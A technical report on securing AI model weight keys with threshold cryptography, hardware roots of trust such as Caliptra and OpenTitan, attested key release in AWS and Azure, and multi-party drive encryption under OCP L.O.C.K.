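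C₁ = rG, C₂ = Enc(H(rY), K)

H is a hash function that turns a point into a symmetric key. When a recipient asks to unwrap K, each holder multiplies C₁ by its share and sends the result, and the recipient combines t of these:

Dᵢ = xᵢC₁

Σ λᵢDᵢ = (Σ λᵢxᵢ)C₁ = xC₁ = rY

The recipient hashes rY and decrypts C₂. With the numbers from the Shamir example (x = 11, here in a toy group of 17 points), holders 1 and 3 send 16C₁ and 9C₁. The recipient computes 10 × 16C₁ + 8 × 9C₁ = 232C₁ = 11C₁, which is xC₁.

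The private key x exists whole only on the machine that split it. With distributed key generation, in which the holders create their shares jointly, it never exists whole anywhere. But after the combination, the recipient decrypts C₂ and has the whole weight key K in its memory, just as it would after rebuilding K from Shamir shares. An attacker who reads that memory can decrypt every copy of the weights, even if the holders refuse later requests.

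| Construction | What a holder keeps | What it sends | What the recipient has whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir sharing of K | a share of K | the share | K |
| All-of-n with a derived outer key | its own secret | the secret | M and K |
| Threshold ElGamal | a share of x | xᵢC₁ | K and the point rY, but not x |

Partial decryption is more useful when there are many weight keys. A holder can keep one share of x and help unwrap the keys of a hundred models, and a recipient that opens one model learns nothing that would open the other 99. If the holders instead released shares of a common outer key, the first recipient could unwrap all hundred. Shamir sharing avoids this only if the developer splits every weight key separately, and each holder then stores about 32 bytes per model. That is too little storage to be a strong reason to prefer ElGamal, though one share is simpler to manage than a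 hundred.

The partial results need as much protection in transit as shares do, because anyone who collects t of them can compute rY. The holders also have to check what they multiply. Suppose an attacker is allowed to open model A but wants model B. The attacker doubles C₁ from B's wrapped key and submits the result as a request for A. The holders' combined answer is 2rY, which the attacker halves to get rY, the point that opens B. Victor Shoup and Rosario Gennaro's threshold scheme prevents this by attaching a proof that whoever made the ciphertext knew r. A simpler defence in this setting is for the developer to sign each wrapped key together with the model's name, and for holders to refuse unsigned ones.

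### Which steps each chip can do

The specifications of the two chips allow the following:

| Step | Caliptra's own commands | MCU firmware beside Caliptra | OpenTitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store a share and re-encrypt it for a recipient | supply the keys and ciphers | yes | yes |
| Rebuild a key from Shamir shares | no | in its own software | in its own software |
| Derive one key from several secrets | yes | yes | yes |
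| Multiply a given point by a long-term share | no | in its own software | yes |
| Add partial results | no | in its own software | with a custom program |

The recipient enclave normally rebuilds the key and adds the partial results, so those gaps matter little. The important gap is that Caliptra cannot multiply a point by a long-term share.

Caliptra's elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman commands cannot fill that gap, because a caller cannot import a Shamir share for them to use. In the exchange, each side multiplies the other's point by its own private number. CHIPS Alliance splits this into two commands. `CM_ECDH_GENERATE` accepts no key. Caliptra draws a new private number and returns the matching public point, along with the private number encrypted in a 76-byte context. `CM_ECDH_FINISH` takes the other side's point and requires a context that came from `CM_ECDH_GENERATE`. The requests that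 other blocks on the chip can send to the MCU map onto the same two commands, so they cannot be used to import a share either.

Another command also multiplies a point, to return the public key for an imported signing key. However, Caliptra uses the imported value only as a seed for generating the private key. It also multiplies only the curve's fixed starting point, whereas a holder needs to multiply C₁, which changes with every wrapped key.

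An all-of-n version of ElGamal that avoids importing anything would not work on Caliptra. Each chip would generate its own private number, and the public points would be added to form Y. But Caliptra returns the result of the exchange only as an encrypted key package, so the MCU cannot read the coordinate inside or send it to the recipient. Like those packages, the encrypted private number would probably not survive a reset.

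### One coordinate instead of a point

The result is also limited because the elliptic-curve engine computes a point's x and y coordinates but outputs only x, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*. This is enough for Diffie-Hellman, in which both sides only need the same secret number, but it is a problem for threshold ElGamal because the recipient has to add points.

The curve's equation gives y² for any x, so every x-coordinate belongs to two points, D and −D. A recipient who receives only x-coordinates can't tell which of the two each holder computed. In the toy group, the holders' results after multiplication by the Lagrange coefficients are 7C₁ and 4C₁. The correct sum is 11C₁, but if the recipient uses the wrong sign for 4C₁, the sum is 3C₁. Adding the x-coordinates doesn't work either, because the x-coordinate of a sum depends on both coordinates of both points.

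The recipient can try every combination of signs. There are 2ᵗ combinations for t partial results, but flipping every sign turns the final point S into −S, which has the same x-coordinate. If the developer derived the wrapping key from x alone, 2ᵗ⁻¹ candidates remain. The recipient tests each one by trying to decrypt C₂ and checking the authentication tag. This takes at most 2 attempts for a 2-of-3 splitting, 16 for 5-of-9, 65,536 for 17-of-33, and 4.3 billion for 33-of-65. A model developer will probably use only a handful of holders, so trying every combination is practical.

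The engine would also be fast enough. According to CHIPS Alliance, generating a key pair takes 2.27 milliseconds at 400 MHz. Most of that time goes to one point multiplication, so a partial result should take about as long. The engine can take a private key as input, so a later version of Caliptra's firmware could add a command that accepts a long-term share and returns an x-coordinate in the clear. Until then, the MCU would have to do the multiplication in its own software, with the share unencrypted in its memory. It would also lose the engine's defences against attackers who measure power consumption, such as the random 192-bit blinding factor used in calculations with the private number.

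### OpenTitan's library and big-number engine

OpenTitan's guide to its cryptographic library describes Diffie-Hellman functions that take a private key from the caller. The owner's firmware can load a key share as that private key, pass in C₁ as the other party's public key, and get a partial result. For the P-256 curve, the guide describes the result as "the affine point d*Q in Boolean shares", where "shares" means the two parts in which the library stores each secret in memory, not key shares on different devices. An affine point normally has both coordinates, but Diffie-Hellman functions often return only x, and the guide's entry for P-384 doesn't specify which, so a developer should check the code.

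The library also offers X25519, a popular form of Diffie-Hellman on another curve, which would be a bad choice here. X25519 "clamps" the private key before use, forcing some of its bits to fixed values. This is harmless for a random key, but it changes a Shamir share, so the recipient's sum no longer gives rY.

If the library's functions return too little, the owner can write new ones. OpenTitan does its elliptic-curve arithmetic on OTBN, a coprocessor with 256-bit registers that runs programs supplied by the firmware. A custom program could return both coordinates, multiply a partial result by its Lagrange coefficient or add several points. This needs no new hardware, but the owner would have to protect the new program against power measurements and deliberately induced faults, as the library's existing programs are protected. The guide recommends that no software in the firmware other than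 the library access the cryptographic hardware, so the safest route is probably to extend the library and have experts review the change.

OpenTitan also makes the all-of-n version of ElGamal practical. Each chip's key manager derives a private number xᵢ and sends it straight to OTBN, out of the firmware's reach, and the chip publishes the point xᵢG. The developer adds the points to get Y, and the recipient adds the partial results without any coefficients. As with Caliptra's Key Vault, an attacker who takes over the firmware can use the secret but not copy it. Shamir shares cannot have this protection because they come from outside the chip and must pass through the firmware. Each chip must prove that it holds xᵢ before the developer accepts its point. Otherwise, a dishonest last participant could choose a point that cancels out the others.

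### Enclaves as holders: the SpliTEE experiments

Computing enclaves can easily do the arithmetic, but designers must decide how much of the key each one should hold. *Performance and Security of TEE-Based Threshold Cryptography* (Haller, Leinweber and colleagues, 2026) compares two options. The paper's software library, SpliTEE, performs threshold decryption and signing, and generates common coins, which are random numbers that several parties agree on and none can predict alone.

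In the common-key variant, every enclave has the whole private key. A party approves a decryption by signing the ciphertext, and an enclave that receives valid signatures from t different parties decrypts it with ordinary, fast cryptography. The enclave's software enforces the threshold, and an attacker who breaks any single enclave gets the whole private key. The honest parties can still get correct results, because the attacker cannot forge their approvals or stop them from decrypting.

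In the split-key variant, each enclave has only one share. It computes a partial result and signs it, and the signature certifies that the approved code did the calculation with the right share. Conventional threshold schemes instead need a mathematical proof for each partial result, which takes longer to check. If an attacker breaks an enclave, the private key stays secret as long as the attacker has fewer than t shares. But the parties lose the guarantee of a correct result, because the attacker can sign false partial results.

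SpliTEE's encryption reveals when the combined key is wrong, so the parties can try different sets of t partial results until one works, which also identifies whoever sent a bad one. There are at most three sets to try for 2-of-3 and 126 for 5-of-9, but about 1.17 billion for 17-of-33. Haller and colleagues expect this search to be rare, since an attacker must first break an enclave and is then excluded from the system.

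They tested the library on 20 servers with Intel SGX enclaves, comparing both variants with conventional threshold schemes that use no enclaves. Group sizes ran from 2-of-3 to 65-of-129. For each setting, they averaged 15 runs of 30 operations. The table gives speed-ups over the conventional schemes:

| Operation | Common key | Split key |
|---|---|---|
| Decryption | 1.4× (2-of-3) to 2.2× (65-of-129) | 1.2× (2-of-3) to 2.5× (65-of-129) |
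| Signing | 20.7× (2-of-3) to 27.5× (17-of-33) | 2.2× (2-of-3) to 4× (33-of-65) |
| Common coin | 1.4× (2-of-3) to 1.8× (65-of-129) | 1.8× to 2× from 9-of-17 upwards, without a way to identify culprits |

Most of the gain comes from checking partial results. For decryption, each check takes eight point multiplications in a conventional scheme, while checking an enclave's signature takes two. Signing gains most in the common-key variant because the enclave can use an ordinary signature scheme on a fast curve, whereas the split-key variant does almost half its multiplications on a slower curve. For decryption, the split-key variant is slightly faster from 17-of-33 upwards. Skipping a check that the enclave repeats anyway could make the common-key variant faster at those sizes too.

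For weight keys, the speed-ups hardly matter, because a recipient unwraps the key only at start-up. The common-key variant would therefore give up the main benefit of splitting for almost no gain. The split-key variant is the better model for a developer to copy, except that the holders of a weight key should encrypt their partial results to the recipient enclave, whereas SpliTEE's parties broadcast theirs to one another.

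### Why ML-KEM is hard to split

A quantum computer could recover x from Y, so threshold ElGamal offers no lasting protection to a wrapped key that somebody copies today. ML-KEM, the obvious post-quantum replacement, is hard to split.

ML-KEM decryption begins by multiplying part of the ciphertext by the private key and subtracting the result from another part, which leaves a short message plus some noise. Holders with shares of the private key could each do part of that multiplication, but they would have to add extra noise to every answer. Without it, an attacker could recover the shares by solving ordinary linear equations. ElGamal doesn't need this extra noise because nobody can practically recover xᵢ from xᵢC₁.

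The next step is harder to split. The receiver hashes the message, uses the hash to encrypt the message again, and compares the result with the ciphertext it received. It returns the real secret only if the two match exactly, and a random-looking value otherwise. On one type of processor, the widely used library wolfSSL compared only 1,536 of the ciphertext's 1,568 bytes, and *Incomplete Ciphertext Comparison in ML-KEM* (Das, 2026) shows that such a gap can lead to recovery of the private key. A split version therefore cannot simply leave out the check.

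The recipient enclave also cannot do the check alone after combining the holders' answers, because it would see the message before knowing whether the ciphertext was genuine. An attacker who had taken over the enclave could submit altered ciphertexts, observe the results and gradually work out the private key, which partial decryption should prevent. Instead, the holders would have to hash, re-encrypt and compare together without any of them seeing the message. Hash functions work on individual bits, while the shares are numbers modulo a prime, so the holders would also have to convert between the two. Chip designers face a similar problem when they mask a message inside a single device, and *Ciphertext Malleability in Lattice-Based KEMs as a Countermeasure to Side Channel Analysis* (2024) describes masked hashing as "costly but necessary".

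Researchers have instead designed new schemes that are easier to split. *A Lattice-Based IND-CCA Threshold KEM from the BCHK+ Transform* (Lapiha and Prest, 2025) describes one that avoids the joint check, but its ciphertexts take up 540 KiB. *IND-CCA Lattice Threshold KEM under 30 KiB* (Boudgoust, Lapiha and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to about 30 KiB at 128-bit security, for thresholds up to 32. A 256-bit version that can also identify misbehaving holders needs 61.7 KiB, about 40 times as much as the largest version of ML-KEM. That size is acceptable for a key that a machine unwraps once at start-up, but the holders must exchange three rounds of messages, which is awkward for chips in different buildings. *Proving Threshold Regev PKE from Adaptive Hint-MLWE* (Hwang, Katsumata and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme without that exchange, but it is an August 2026 preprint, and others still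 need time to check it for flaws. Neither chip has commands for any of these schemes.

If the developer signed each wrapped key and the holders rejected any without a valid signature, an attacker could not submit altered ones, and a simpler scheme without the check might be enough. The holders would still have to add noise, and the developer would rely on a custom design that few experts had reviewed.

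Shamir sharing avoids the problem because its secrecy doesn't depend on any calculation being hard. Only the delivery of each share needs post-quantum encryption, and ordinary ML-KEM can provide it because the recipient holds its whole private key. Caliptra 2.1 can already do its side of this. OpenTitan may be able to as well. Google lists ML-KEM only for the second-generation chip, but the current library guide includes ML-KEM-1024, and the library is still labeled as the one for Earl Grey. A developer who wants post-quantum protection from either chip should therefore plan to release Shamir shares rather than use partial decryption.

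## How a chip decides to release its share

With Shamir sharing, a holder releases its share every time a machine starts serving the model. It must first verify that the request comes from a genuine processor and GPU, that both are running software the developer has approved, and that only that machine can read the reply. Caliptra and OpenTitan can prove such facts about themselves, but checking them for another machine is a separate task. Any device or service that does this checking for the chip can also cause it to release its share to the wrong machine.

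### One release, from challenge to log entry

Suppose a recipient enclave needs one holder's share of the key for model A. A safe exchange has six steps:

1. The holder draws a random 32-byte challenge n and sends it to the enclave.
2. The enclave generates a fresh key pair with public key P and computes d = H(n ‖ P ‖ "model A").
3. The enclave's processor signs a report containing d and the measurement of the virtual machine. The GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings, using a challenge derived from d.
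4. The holder computes d for itself and compares it with both reports. It then checks the signatures, the certificates behind them, the revocation lists, and the measurements against its release policy.
5. The holder writes a log entry, encrypts the share to P and sends it.
6. The enclave decrypts the share, and rebuilds the weight key once it has t of them.

Intel's and AMD's processor reports each have a 64-byte field for data the enclave chooses, which is large enough to hold d. An enclave that contacts three holders can hash all three challenges into one d and send the same set of reports to each holder. Each holder then needs the full list of challenges to recompute d, and it checks that its own challenge is on the list.

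### What each step prevents

Without the challenge, an attacker could replay an old attestation. Suppose an attacker broke into an accepted enclave, copied its private key from memory and kept its reports, and the developer then repaired the machine and changed the weight key. The attacker could send the old reports from any laptop and decrypt the share of the new key, as long as the old measurements were still on the accepted list. With a challenge, the attacker needs a live machine that will sign a new report. Jegan, Cecchetti and Swift add in *Bellerophon* that a live exchange can expose a machine that has reverted to old firmware, because the signing key it can use depends on the firmware version.

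Key substitution takes less effort. The customer's host relays every message, so it can replace P with its own public key. If the attestation didn't cover P, the reports would pass every check and the holder would encrypt the share to the host. Because d includes P, replacing P makes the value the holder computes differ from the one in the reports.

In a relay attack, the attacker buys a server of the accepted type, runs the developer's approved image on it and forwards the holder's challenge to it. The signatures and measurements are correct, and P belongs to a real enclave, but the share goes to hardware that the attacker can open and probe. To prevent this, the policy has to list individual machines as well as software. Attestation still doesn't show where a listed machine is, so the developer has to take a server off the list if someone carries it away.

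An attacker could also relay only the GPU's part, because the GPU's report identifies the GPU but not the virtual machine it is connected to. The attacker could forward the challenge to a genuine GPU elsewhere while the virtual machine sends the weights to a device that imitates one. To prevent this, software in the virtual machine has to confirm that the GPU at the other end of its encrypted session is the one that signed the report. The holder can't observe this check, so it relies on the processor's measurement, which shows that the virtual machine contains the code to perform it.

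The certificates connect each signature to a manufacturer. Without them, an attacker could generate a signing key and use it to sign any report. The revocation lists exclude devices whose keys have leaked. Expiry dates are a poor substitute for these lists. Caliptra's LDevID certificate, for example, is valid until the end of 9999. CHIPS Alliance says there is no general service for revoking it, and advises owners to keep a list of accepted certificates or to revoke a certificate further up the chain.

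A holder that did not check the measurements would release its share to any program running in a genuine enclave, including one that prints the share on the screen.

The policy itself can be out of date. Suppose version 7 accepts an inference image, somebody finds a flaw in that image, and version 8 stops accepting it. An attacker who can restore version 7 on the holder can run the flawed image and get the share. The developer's signature on the policy does not prevent this, because the developer signed version 7 too. The holder must therefore keep the policy's version number in a rollback-proof counter and reject any policy with a lower number. At one fuse per weekly policy, a row of 64 fuses beside Caliptra would last about 15 months, so the developer should increment the counter only for updates that withdraw an approval.

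The log entry allows the developer to notice a theft, though it does not by itself prevent one. If the log shows 41 releases and the developer knows of only 40 start-ups, the extra release needs an explanation. The holder should write the entry before it sends the share, because otherwise an attacker could cut the power between the two steps and leave the release unrecorded.

### Producing attestation and checking it

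CHIPS Alliance designed Caliptra to produce attestation. Its specification works through an example in which a remote verifier wants to confirm that a device has not run a known-bad firmware version, B, since power-on. The verifier sends a challenge and receives six pieces of evidence:

| Evidence from the Caliptra chip | What the verifier does with it |
|---|---|
| Vendor's or owner's endorsement of the LDevID key | decides whether to accept this device |
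| Certificate for the first-stage alias | compares the first firmware stage with known good values |
| Certificate for the runtime alias | rejects the device if B is running now |
| Certificate for a signing key, including a cumulative register | takes the register's value from it |
| Log of the firmware loaded since power-on | replays the log, compares the result with the register and looks for B |
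| Signature over the challenge | confirms that the evidence is current |

If version B ran, it could have falsified other measurements in Caliptra's memory, but it could not have removed its own measurement from the cumulative register. The register's record is strong evidence, but all the work in the right-hand column happens outside Caliptra.

A share holder has to do that work for the recipient's processor and GPU. It needs a parser for X.509 certificates, which Caliptra lacks. Caliptra makes its own certificates by filling in fixed-length templates so that it does not need a full parser. The holder also needs reference values, which are the known good hashes for the virtual machine image, the processor's firmware, and the GPU's driver and firmware. This set of values has to be kept current by adding values for each approved update and removing some whenever a new flaw is found.

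Caliptra's signature commands do only a small part of the checking needed to decide whether to release a share. In CHIPS Alliance's runtime specification, `ECDSA384_SIGNATURE_VERIFY` takes a public key, a signature and a hash from the caller and reports whether the signature is valid for that key and hash. The caller has to establish whose key it is and which document the hash came from. In version 2.1, the command reports a FIPS status of "non-approved" because the caller supplies the hash. It also supports only the P-384 curve. Intel's TDX reports use P-256 signatures and AMD's certificate chain uses RSA signatures, so the surrounding firmware would need its own code to verify both. OpenTitan's library supports RSA, P-256 and P-384.

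CHIPS Alliance calls one Caliptra function a "local verifier", but it is meant to check firmware on the same chip. A neighbouring block submits a hash, and Caliptra reports whether the hash is on a signed list. A designer could perhaps add the measurements of approved recipient enclaves to that list, but Caliptra would still receive no evidence that a submitted hash came from a genuine report. By default, it would also record the hash as if the chip itself had loaded that software.

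Knowing the current time may be the hardest requirement for a small chip, which usually has no battery-backed clock and so loses track of the date in a power cut. An attacker who controls the network could give it last year's revocation list and block the current one. A version counter does not detect this, because last year's list may be the newest one the chip has received. To prevent this, the chip can send a random number to the developer's server before each release, and the server signs the number together with the current versions of the policy and the revocation list. However, the model then cannot start when the server is unreachable, unless the developer lets the chip keep using a list that may be out of date.

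### The chip checks everything itself

On OpenTitan, the owner's firmware could contain the parser, the reference values and the policy, and release the share only after its own checks. The developer would have to trust the chip, its own firmware, and the processor and GPU makers whose attestation it accepts. No other party could approve a release. However, the certificates and reports may come from an attacker, and code that parses complicated input often has bugs. Because the same firmware can decrypt the share, a bug in the parser could expose it.

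The developer can avoid most of the parsing by enrolling machines in advance. The chip stores a hash of each attestation key on each machine and checks signatures against those keys directly. A hundred servers, each with one processor key and eight GPU keys, have 900 keys in total. At 48 bytes per hash, the list takes up about 43 kB, a small part of OpenTitan's 1 MiB of flash. It also serves as the list of individual machines that stops relay attacks. The developer has to maintain the list because, as Jegan and colleagues explain, an Intel machine gets a new certified key with each firmware security update, so the developer would have to enrol the machine again.

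### The chip accepts a signed verdict

The chip can instead leave the checks to an outside verifier. The verifier examines the reports and signs a short statement that the enclave with public key P may have the share for model A. The chip checks that one signature against a key it already has.

The Caliptra subsystem uses a similar exchange to open debug access on a chip in production use. According to CHIPS Alliance, the chip returns its identifier and a 48-byte random challenge. The requester replies with a token containing the identifier, the challenge, the requested level of access, and two signatures, one of them post-quantum. The token is about 7.5 kB, nearly all of it the post-quantum key and signature. If P and the model's name replaced the access level, a token like this could authorise the release of a share.

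With this design, the chip doesn't need a parser, reference values or a clock. It can do without a clock because a verdict that includes a random number the chip has just generated cannot be older than the request. But anyone who steals the verifier's signing key can obtain every share that a verdict from that verifier can release. If all three holders in a 2-of-3 split accept the same verifier, the thief can obtain all three shares, and splitting the model key gives no protection against that thief. Each holder should therefore use a different verifier or require verdicts from two.

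Verifiers can also be large and complicated. Jegan and colleagues object that customers who leave verification to a cloud provider must trust the provider's complex services completely. They consider Intel's separate Trust Authority a large addition to what customers must trust. Running the verifier in an enclave removes the need to trust the cloud provider, but someone must then manage the enclave. A developer that needs to approve only one software image on one type of server could write a much smaller verifier and run it on its own premises.

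The delay from attestation is a minor concern for large models. Jegan and colleagues found that with a network latency of 10 milliseconds, attestation lengthened start-up by 40 to 400% compared with published figures for Amazon's short-lived cloud functions. The same delay would add little to the time a machine takes to load a terabyte of weights.

### Firmware beside the chip checks, then asks

With Caliptra's existing commands, the firmware of the MCU, the companion processor, instead receives and checks the reports, has Caliptra decrypt the stored share, and then has Caliptra encrypt it for the recipient.

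Caliptra's decryption command takes an encrypted key package, the ciphertext and a few cipher settings. It has no field for the recipient's attestation or the release policy, so the MCU's firmware has to check the attestation against the policy before calling Caliptra. An attacker who controls that firmware can remove the check and still get the share decrypted, because the request to Caliptra is the same with or without it.

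The developer therefore has to trust the MCU's whole software stack. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* describes firmware built on Tock, an embedded operating system that separates applications from its kernel. The share-holding code could run as its own application, which should limit the damage from a bug in another application. But chip makers can add their own drivers, which run in the kernel, and a flaw there could expose the share. The firmware kit also includes a stack for attestation over SPDM, a protocol that devices in a server use to identify themselves. In the main specification, the MCU responds to attestation requests, so a share holder would need additional code to evaluate another machine's responses.

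The developer can check the MCU's attestation before delivering the share, but this verifies only the firmware running at the time. Because the storage key does not depend on the firmware, the chip's owner could later install other authorized firmware and decrypt the share. The next attestation might reveal the change, but by then the owner would already have the share.

The MCU must also never hand out the package for the storage key, because another hardware block could use it to decrypt the share without any check of the recipient.

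CHIPS Alliance could fix most of this by adding a Caliptra command that requires a signed verdict and returns the share already encrypted to P.

### Release without a verifier

Jegan and colleagues propose removing the verifier. The developer puts its secrets into the program and encrypts the whole program so that only a genuine processor with the right firmware and a correctly loaded enclave can decrypt it. In their prototype for Intel SGX, the decrypting enclave has just over 1,000 lines of code. The user has to trust 38,600 lines in total, which they compare with up to 650,000 for a commercial secret-management service. For a 40 MB program, start-up took 94% less time than with a verifier 10 milliseconds away.

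The scheme requires processor makers to change their protocols and every machine to have a trusted TPM. It also suits weight keys less well than ordinary secrets, because the operator can start the encrypted program at any time without contacting anyone. No holder can therefore refuse to release its share, even though a developer who learns that a customer's machine has been stolen would want a holder to be able to refuse.

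### Attested release in AWS and Azure

Two large cloud services already release keys to attested machines. Amazon's AWS Key Management Service (KMS) itself checks the attestation, while the key store in Microsoft's Azure relies on a signed result from an attestation service.

An AWS Nitro enclave sends KMS a signed attestation document with its request. AWS says KMS encrypts its response under the public key in that document. The same method works for whole virtual machines through NitroTPM, which is probably the better fit for a model that needs GPUs. The customer writes the accepted measurements into the key's policy as conditions, using either a hash of the whole image or the values of individual registers, and KMS enforces them.

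With Nitro, AWS makes the hardware, checks the attestation and guards the key. Jegan and colleagues leave Nitro out of their analysis because they assume that the hardware maker and the cloud operator do not collude, and AWS is both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a third party has verified the design and that AWS promises in its service terms that its operators have no access.

The customer's own administrators may be a bigger risk. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* says the attestation condition can go in both the key's own policy and IAM policies, which set permissions across a customer's account. Anjuna, which sells enclave software, warns in *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves* about letting IAM policies govern the key, because any IAM administrator in the account could then write a policy that bypasses the attestation condition. The condition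 may also be missing from the start. The cloud-security scanner Prowler has a check for this, *kms_key_enclave_attestation_not_enforced*, and rates it as high severity because a compromised host with permission to decrypt could use the key directly.

In Azure, a confidential virtual machine first obtains a signed token from an attestation service. The HSM-backed service that stores the key, either Key Vault Premium or Managed HSM, then checks the token against the key's release policy. The policy names the attestation service and the claims the token must contain. The machine also needs ordinary permission to request the key.

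One policy in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* checks who signed the enclave's software. A check like this keeps working after software updates, but on its own it would accept an old, flawed version from the same signer. The policy should therefore also require a minimum version.

The token must include the recipient's public RSA key. According to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar*, the service encrypts the released key to the first suitable public key in a particular list in the token. Microsoft notes that a confidential virtual machine's token may contain another key outside this list, which Key Vault will not use. A developer who reviews the protection of that key by mistake could miss a weakness in the one Key Vault does use. RSA also gives the reply no lasting protection against quantum computers.

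Azure has a good defense against an attacker who takes over an administrator's account and edits the release policy. Microsoft's *KeyReleasePolicy interface* lets the customer mark the policy as immutable, after which nobody can change it. But if the policy lists exact measurements, the next version of the software can't obtain the key. The developer then has to create a new key with a new policy and wrap the weight key again, though an immutable policy seems worth the extra work.

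The two services and the two chips differ most in who can change the rules:

| Share holder | Who checks the attestation | Who enforces the policy | Who can change the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | KMS | KMS | the key's administrators, and any IAM administrator if IAM policies govern the key |
| Azure Key Vault or Managed HSM | an attestation service named in the policy | the key store | the key's administrators, or nobody if the policy is immutable |
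| OpenTitan checking for itself | the owner's firmware | the owner's firmware | the chip's owner, which can be the developer |
| Caliptra with an MCU | the MCU's firmware | the MCU's firmware | whoever can sign the MCU's firmware |

A developer could use either cloud service as one of several share holders by encrypting a share under a key stored there. Azure looks more promising for a model in a customer's building, because AWS describes attestation support only for its own enclaves and virtual machines. Microsoft says its key release may work with tokens from any attestation server that follows the required format, so a machine outside Azure might qualify. The developer could then put one share in its own Azure account, under an immutable policy, and another on an OpenTitan chip that it owns in the customer's building. The customer's administrators could not change the rules for either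 share, but with a 2-of-2 split the model could not start without a connection to Azure.

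## A working case: storage drives that need several parties' secrets

Caliptra already has one application in which several parties must each supply a secret before a key becomes usable. The Open Compute Project (2025), an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware designs, released version 1.0 of OCP L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key management) that September. It makes the Caliptra block inside a storage drive the drive's key manager. Caliptra's general-purpose commands leave a key share unencrypted in the memory of the MCU, Caliptra's companion processor, but L.O.C.K. avoids this for the key that decrypts the drive. The drive then sends decrypted data to its host, however, which limits how well the design can protect model weights.

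### Why cloud providers destroy old drives

A self-encrypting drive has an encryption engine between the host connection and the storage medium. The engine uses a media key to encrypt all data on the way in and decrypt it on the way out, at full speed. Destroying every copy of the media key erases the drive. Cloud providers generally don't trust drives to do this properly, so by default they physically destroy old drives. The Open Compute Project wants to make erasure reliable enough that providers can reuse drives.

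A conventional drive's firmware handles the media key, so a firmware bug can leak the key or leave a copy behind. L.O.C.K. assumes an attacker with a nation-state's resources. The attacker may intercept the drive in the supply chain, steal it from a data centre, take it apart, and run any firmware on it, even firmware signed with a stolen vendor key. They may also collect debug logs from a running drive and steal it later. L.O.C.K. does not try to stop someone with physical access from making the drive unusable.

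Huffman and Prewitt (2024) presented an early version in which a separate block managed the keys, and Caliptra supplied it with root secrets and attestation. In version 1.0, Caliptra manages the keys itself. This requires Caliptra 2.1 or later in subsystem mode, with the drive's firmware running on the MCU. The firmware controls which media key is loaded and when, but never has access to the key.

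### From the data key to the media key

Several other keys protect the media key:

| Key | Who controls it | Where it is between uses |
|---|---|---|
| Data key | the data's owner, for example through a PIN | with the drive firmware or the host |
| Multi-party keys (any number, or none) | one outside party each | on the drive, encrypted |
| Soft epoch key | the drive firmware | in flash |
| Hard epoch key | Caliptra | nowhere; Caliptra derives it at power-on from a seed in fuses and the chip's own secret |
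| Media key | Caliptra | on the drive, encrypted, or nowhere if Caliptra derives it each time |

Each outside party has a 256-bit access key, which the drive never stores permanently. The access key unlocks that party's multi-party key, a random number that Caliptra generated when the party joined. Write h and s for the hard and soft epoch keys, d for the data key, aᵢ for party i's access key and mᵢ for its multi-party key. Caliptra computes:

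E = KDF(h, s)

Lᵢ = KDF(E, aᵢ)

Z = KDF(E, d, m₁, …, mₙ)

KDF is a key derivation function based on HMAC. Lᵢ encrypts mᵢ for storage, and the derived secret Z protects the media key. Caliptra adds the multi-party keys to Z one at a time. The drive firmware must supply them in the same order every time, because a different order gives a different Z.

Caliptra can either generate a random media key and encrypt it under Z, or derive the media key from Z whenever the drive needs it. In both cases, the media key is unavailable if any input is missing, so L.O.C.K. is an all-of-n combination whose inputs include the chip's own epoch keys. With no multi-party keys, the drive works like an ordinary self-encrypting drive.

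The multi-party keys allow an access key to change without changing Z. Caliptra decrypts mᵢ with the old access key and encrypts it again with the new one. If Caliptra fed the access keys straight into Z, changing any of them would also change Z and any media key derived from it, making the data unreadable.

### Unlocking a drive after a power cut

Suppose a drive in a customer's building contains a model's weights. To unlock it, the drive needs the customer's PIN, an access key from the customer's key service and an access key from the developer's server. After a power cut, the drive gets its media key back in six steps:

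1. Caliptra generates new key pairs for receiving access keys. They use HPKE, an internet standard for encrypting a message to a public key, with a choice of elliptic-curve cryptography, ML-KEM or both together.
2. The drive firmware issues a certificate for one of the public keys. The developer's server fetches it and checks it together with the DICE certificates that lead back to the vendor.
3. The server encrypts its access key to that public key. The customer's host relays the encrypted access key but cannot read it.
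4. Caliptra decrypts the access key, uses it to decrypt the developer's multi-party key, and encrypts the multi-party key again under a temporary key. The drive firmware keeps this package in memory. The customer's key service then goes through the same exchange.
5. The drive firmware gives Caliptra the data key, the soft epoch key and the two packages, and Caliptra computes Z.
6. Caliptra decrypts the media key into its Key Vault, the storage that firmware can use but not read. Caliptra's hardware then copies the key directly into a register of the encryption engine.

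The MCU's boot code sets and locks the address of that register at power-on, so later firmware can't redirect the key to ordinary memory. The drive firmware supplies a 20-byte label identifying the data the key is for and, optionally, 32 bytes of settings such as the mode of operation. On a production drive, no other component may load media keys into the engine, and the engine must erase them when it loses power.

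The temporary key lets Caliptra replace its HPKE key pairs without asking every party for its access key again. But the package made in step 4 stays valid until the next full power cycle. If the developer changes its mind an hour after unlocking, refusing further requests has no effect on a drive that is still running.

The certificate in step 2 may be a weak point. In an earlier revision of the Open Compute Project's specification, Caliptra vouched for the public key. The drive firmware now does this, using a signing key that depends on the firmware's measurement. An attacker who controls the drive firmware could therefore certify their own public key and read the access key that the developer sends. The developer could detect replaced firmware from the wrong measurement in the certificate chain, but if the attacker had exploited a bug in approved firmware, the measurement could still look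 correct.

A stolen access key is useless on another drive, because Lᵢ also depends on the hard epoch key. But someone who has both the access key and the drive no longer needs the developer's consent. Changing the access key may not help, because an attacker who saved the old encrypted multi-party key can still open it with the old access key. The developer would then have to insist on a new media key or on erasing the drive.

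### What Caliptra's firmware can still read

The drive firmware cannot read the secrets that Caliptra holds, but Caliptra's own firmware can read some of them. The Open Compute Project lists these exceptions and the reasons for them:

| Secret that Caliptra's firmware can read | Reason |
|---|---|
| Soft epoch key | the drive firmware stores it and passes it in |
| Data key | the drive firmware passes it in |
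| HPKE private keys | results computed from a vault key must stay in the vault, but HPKE needs them in calculations that the vault does not support |
| Access keys | they arrive encrypted to the HPKE keys, which the firmware can already read |
| Multi-party keys, while decrypted | the firmware must re-encrypt them when a party changes its access key, and the AES engine cannot encrypt data from the vault |
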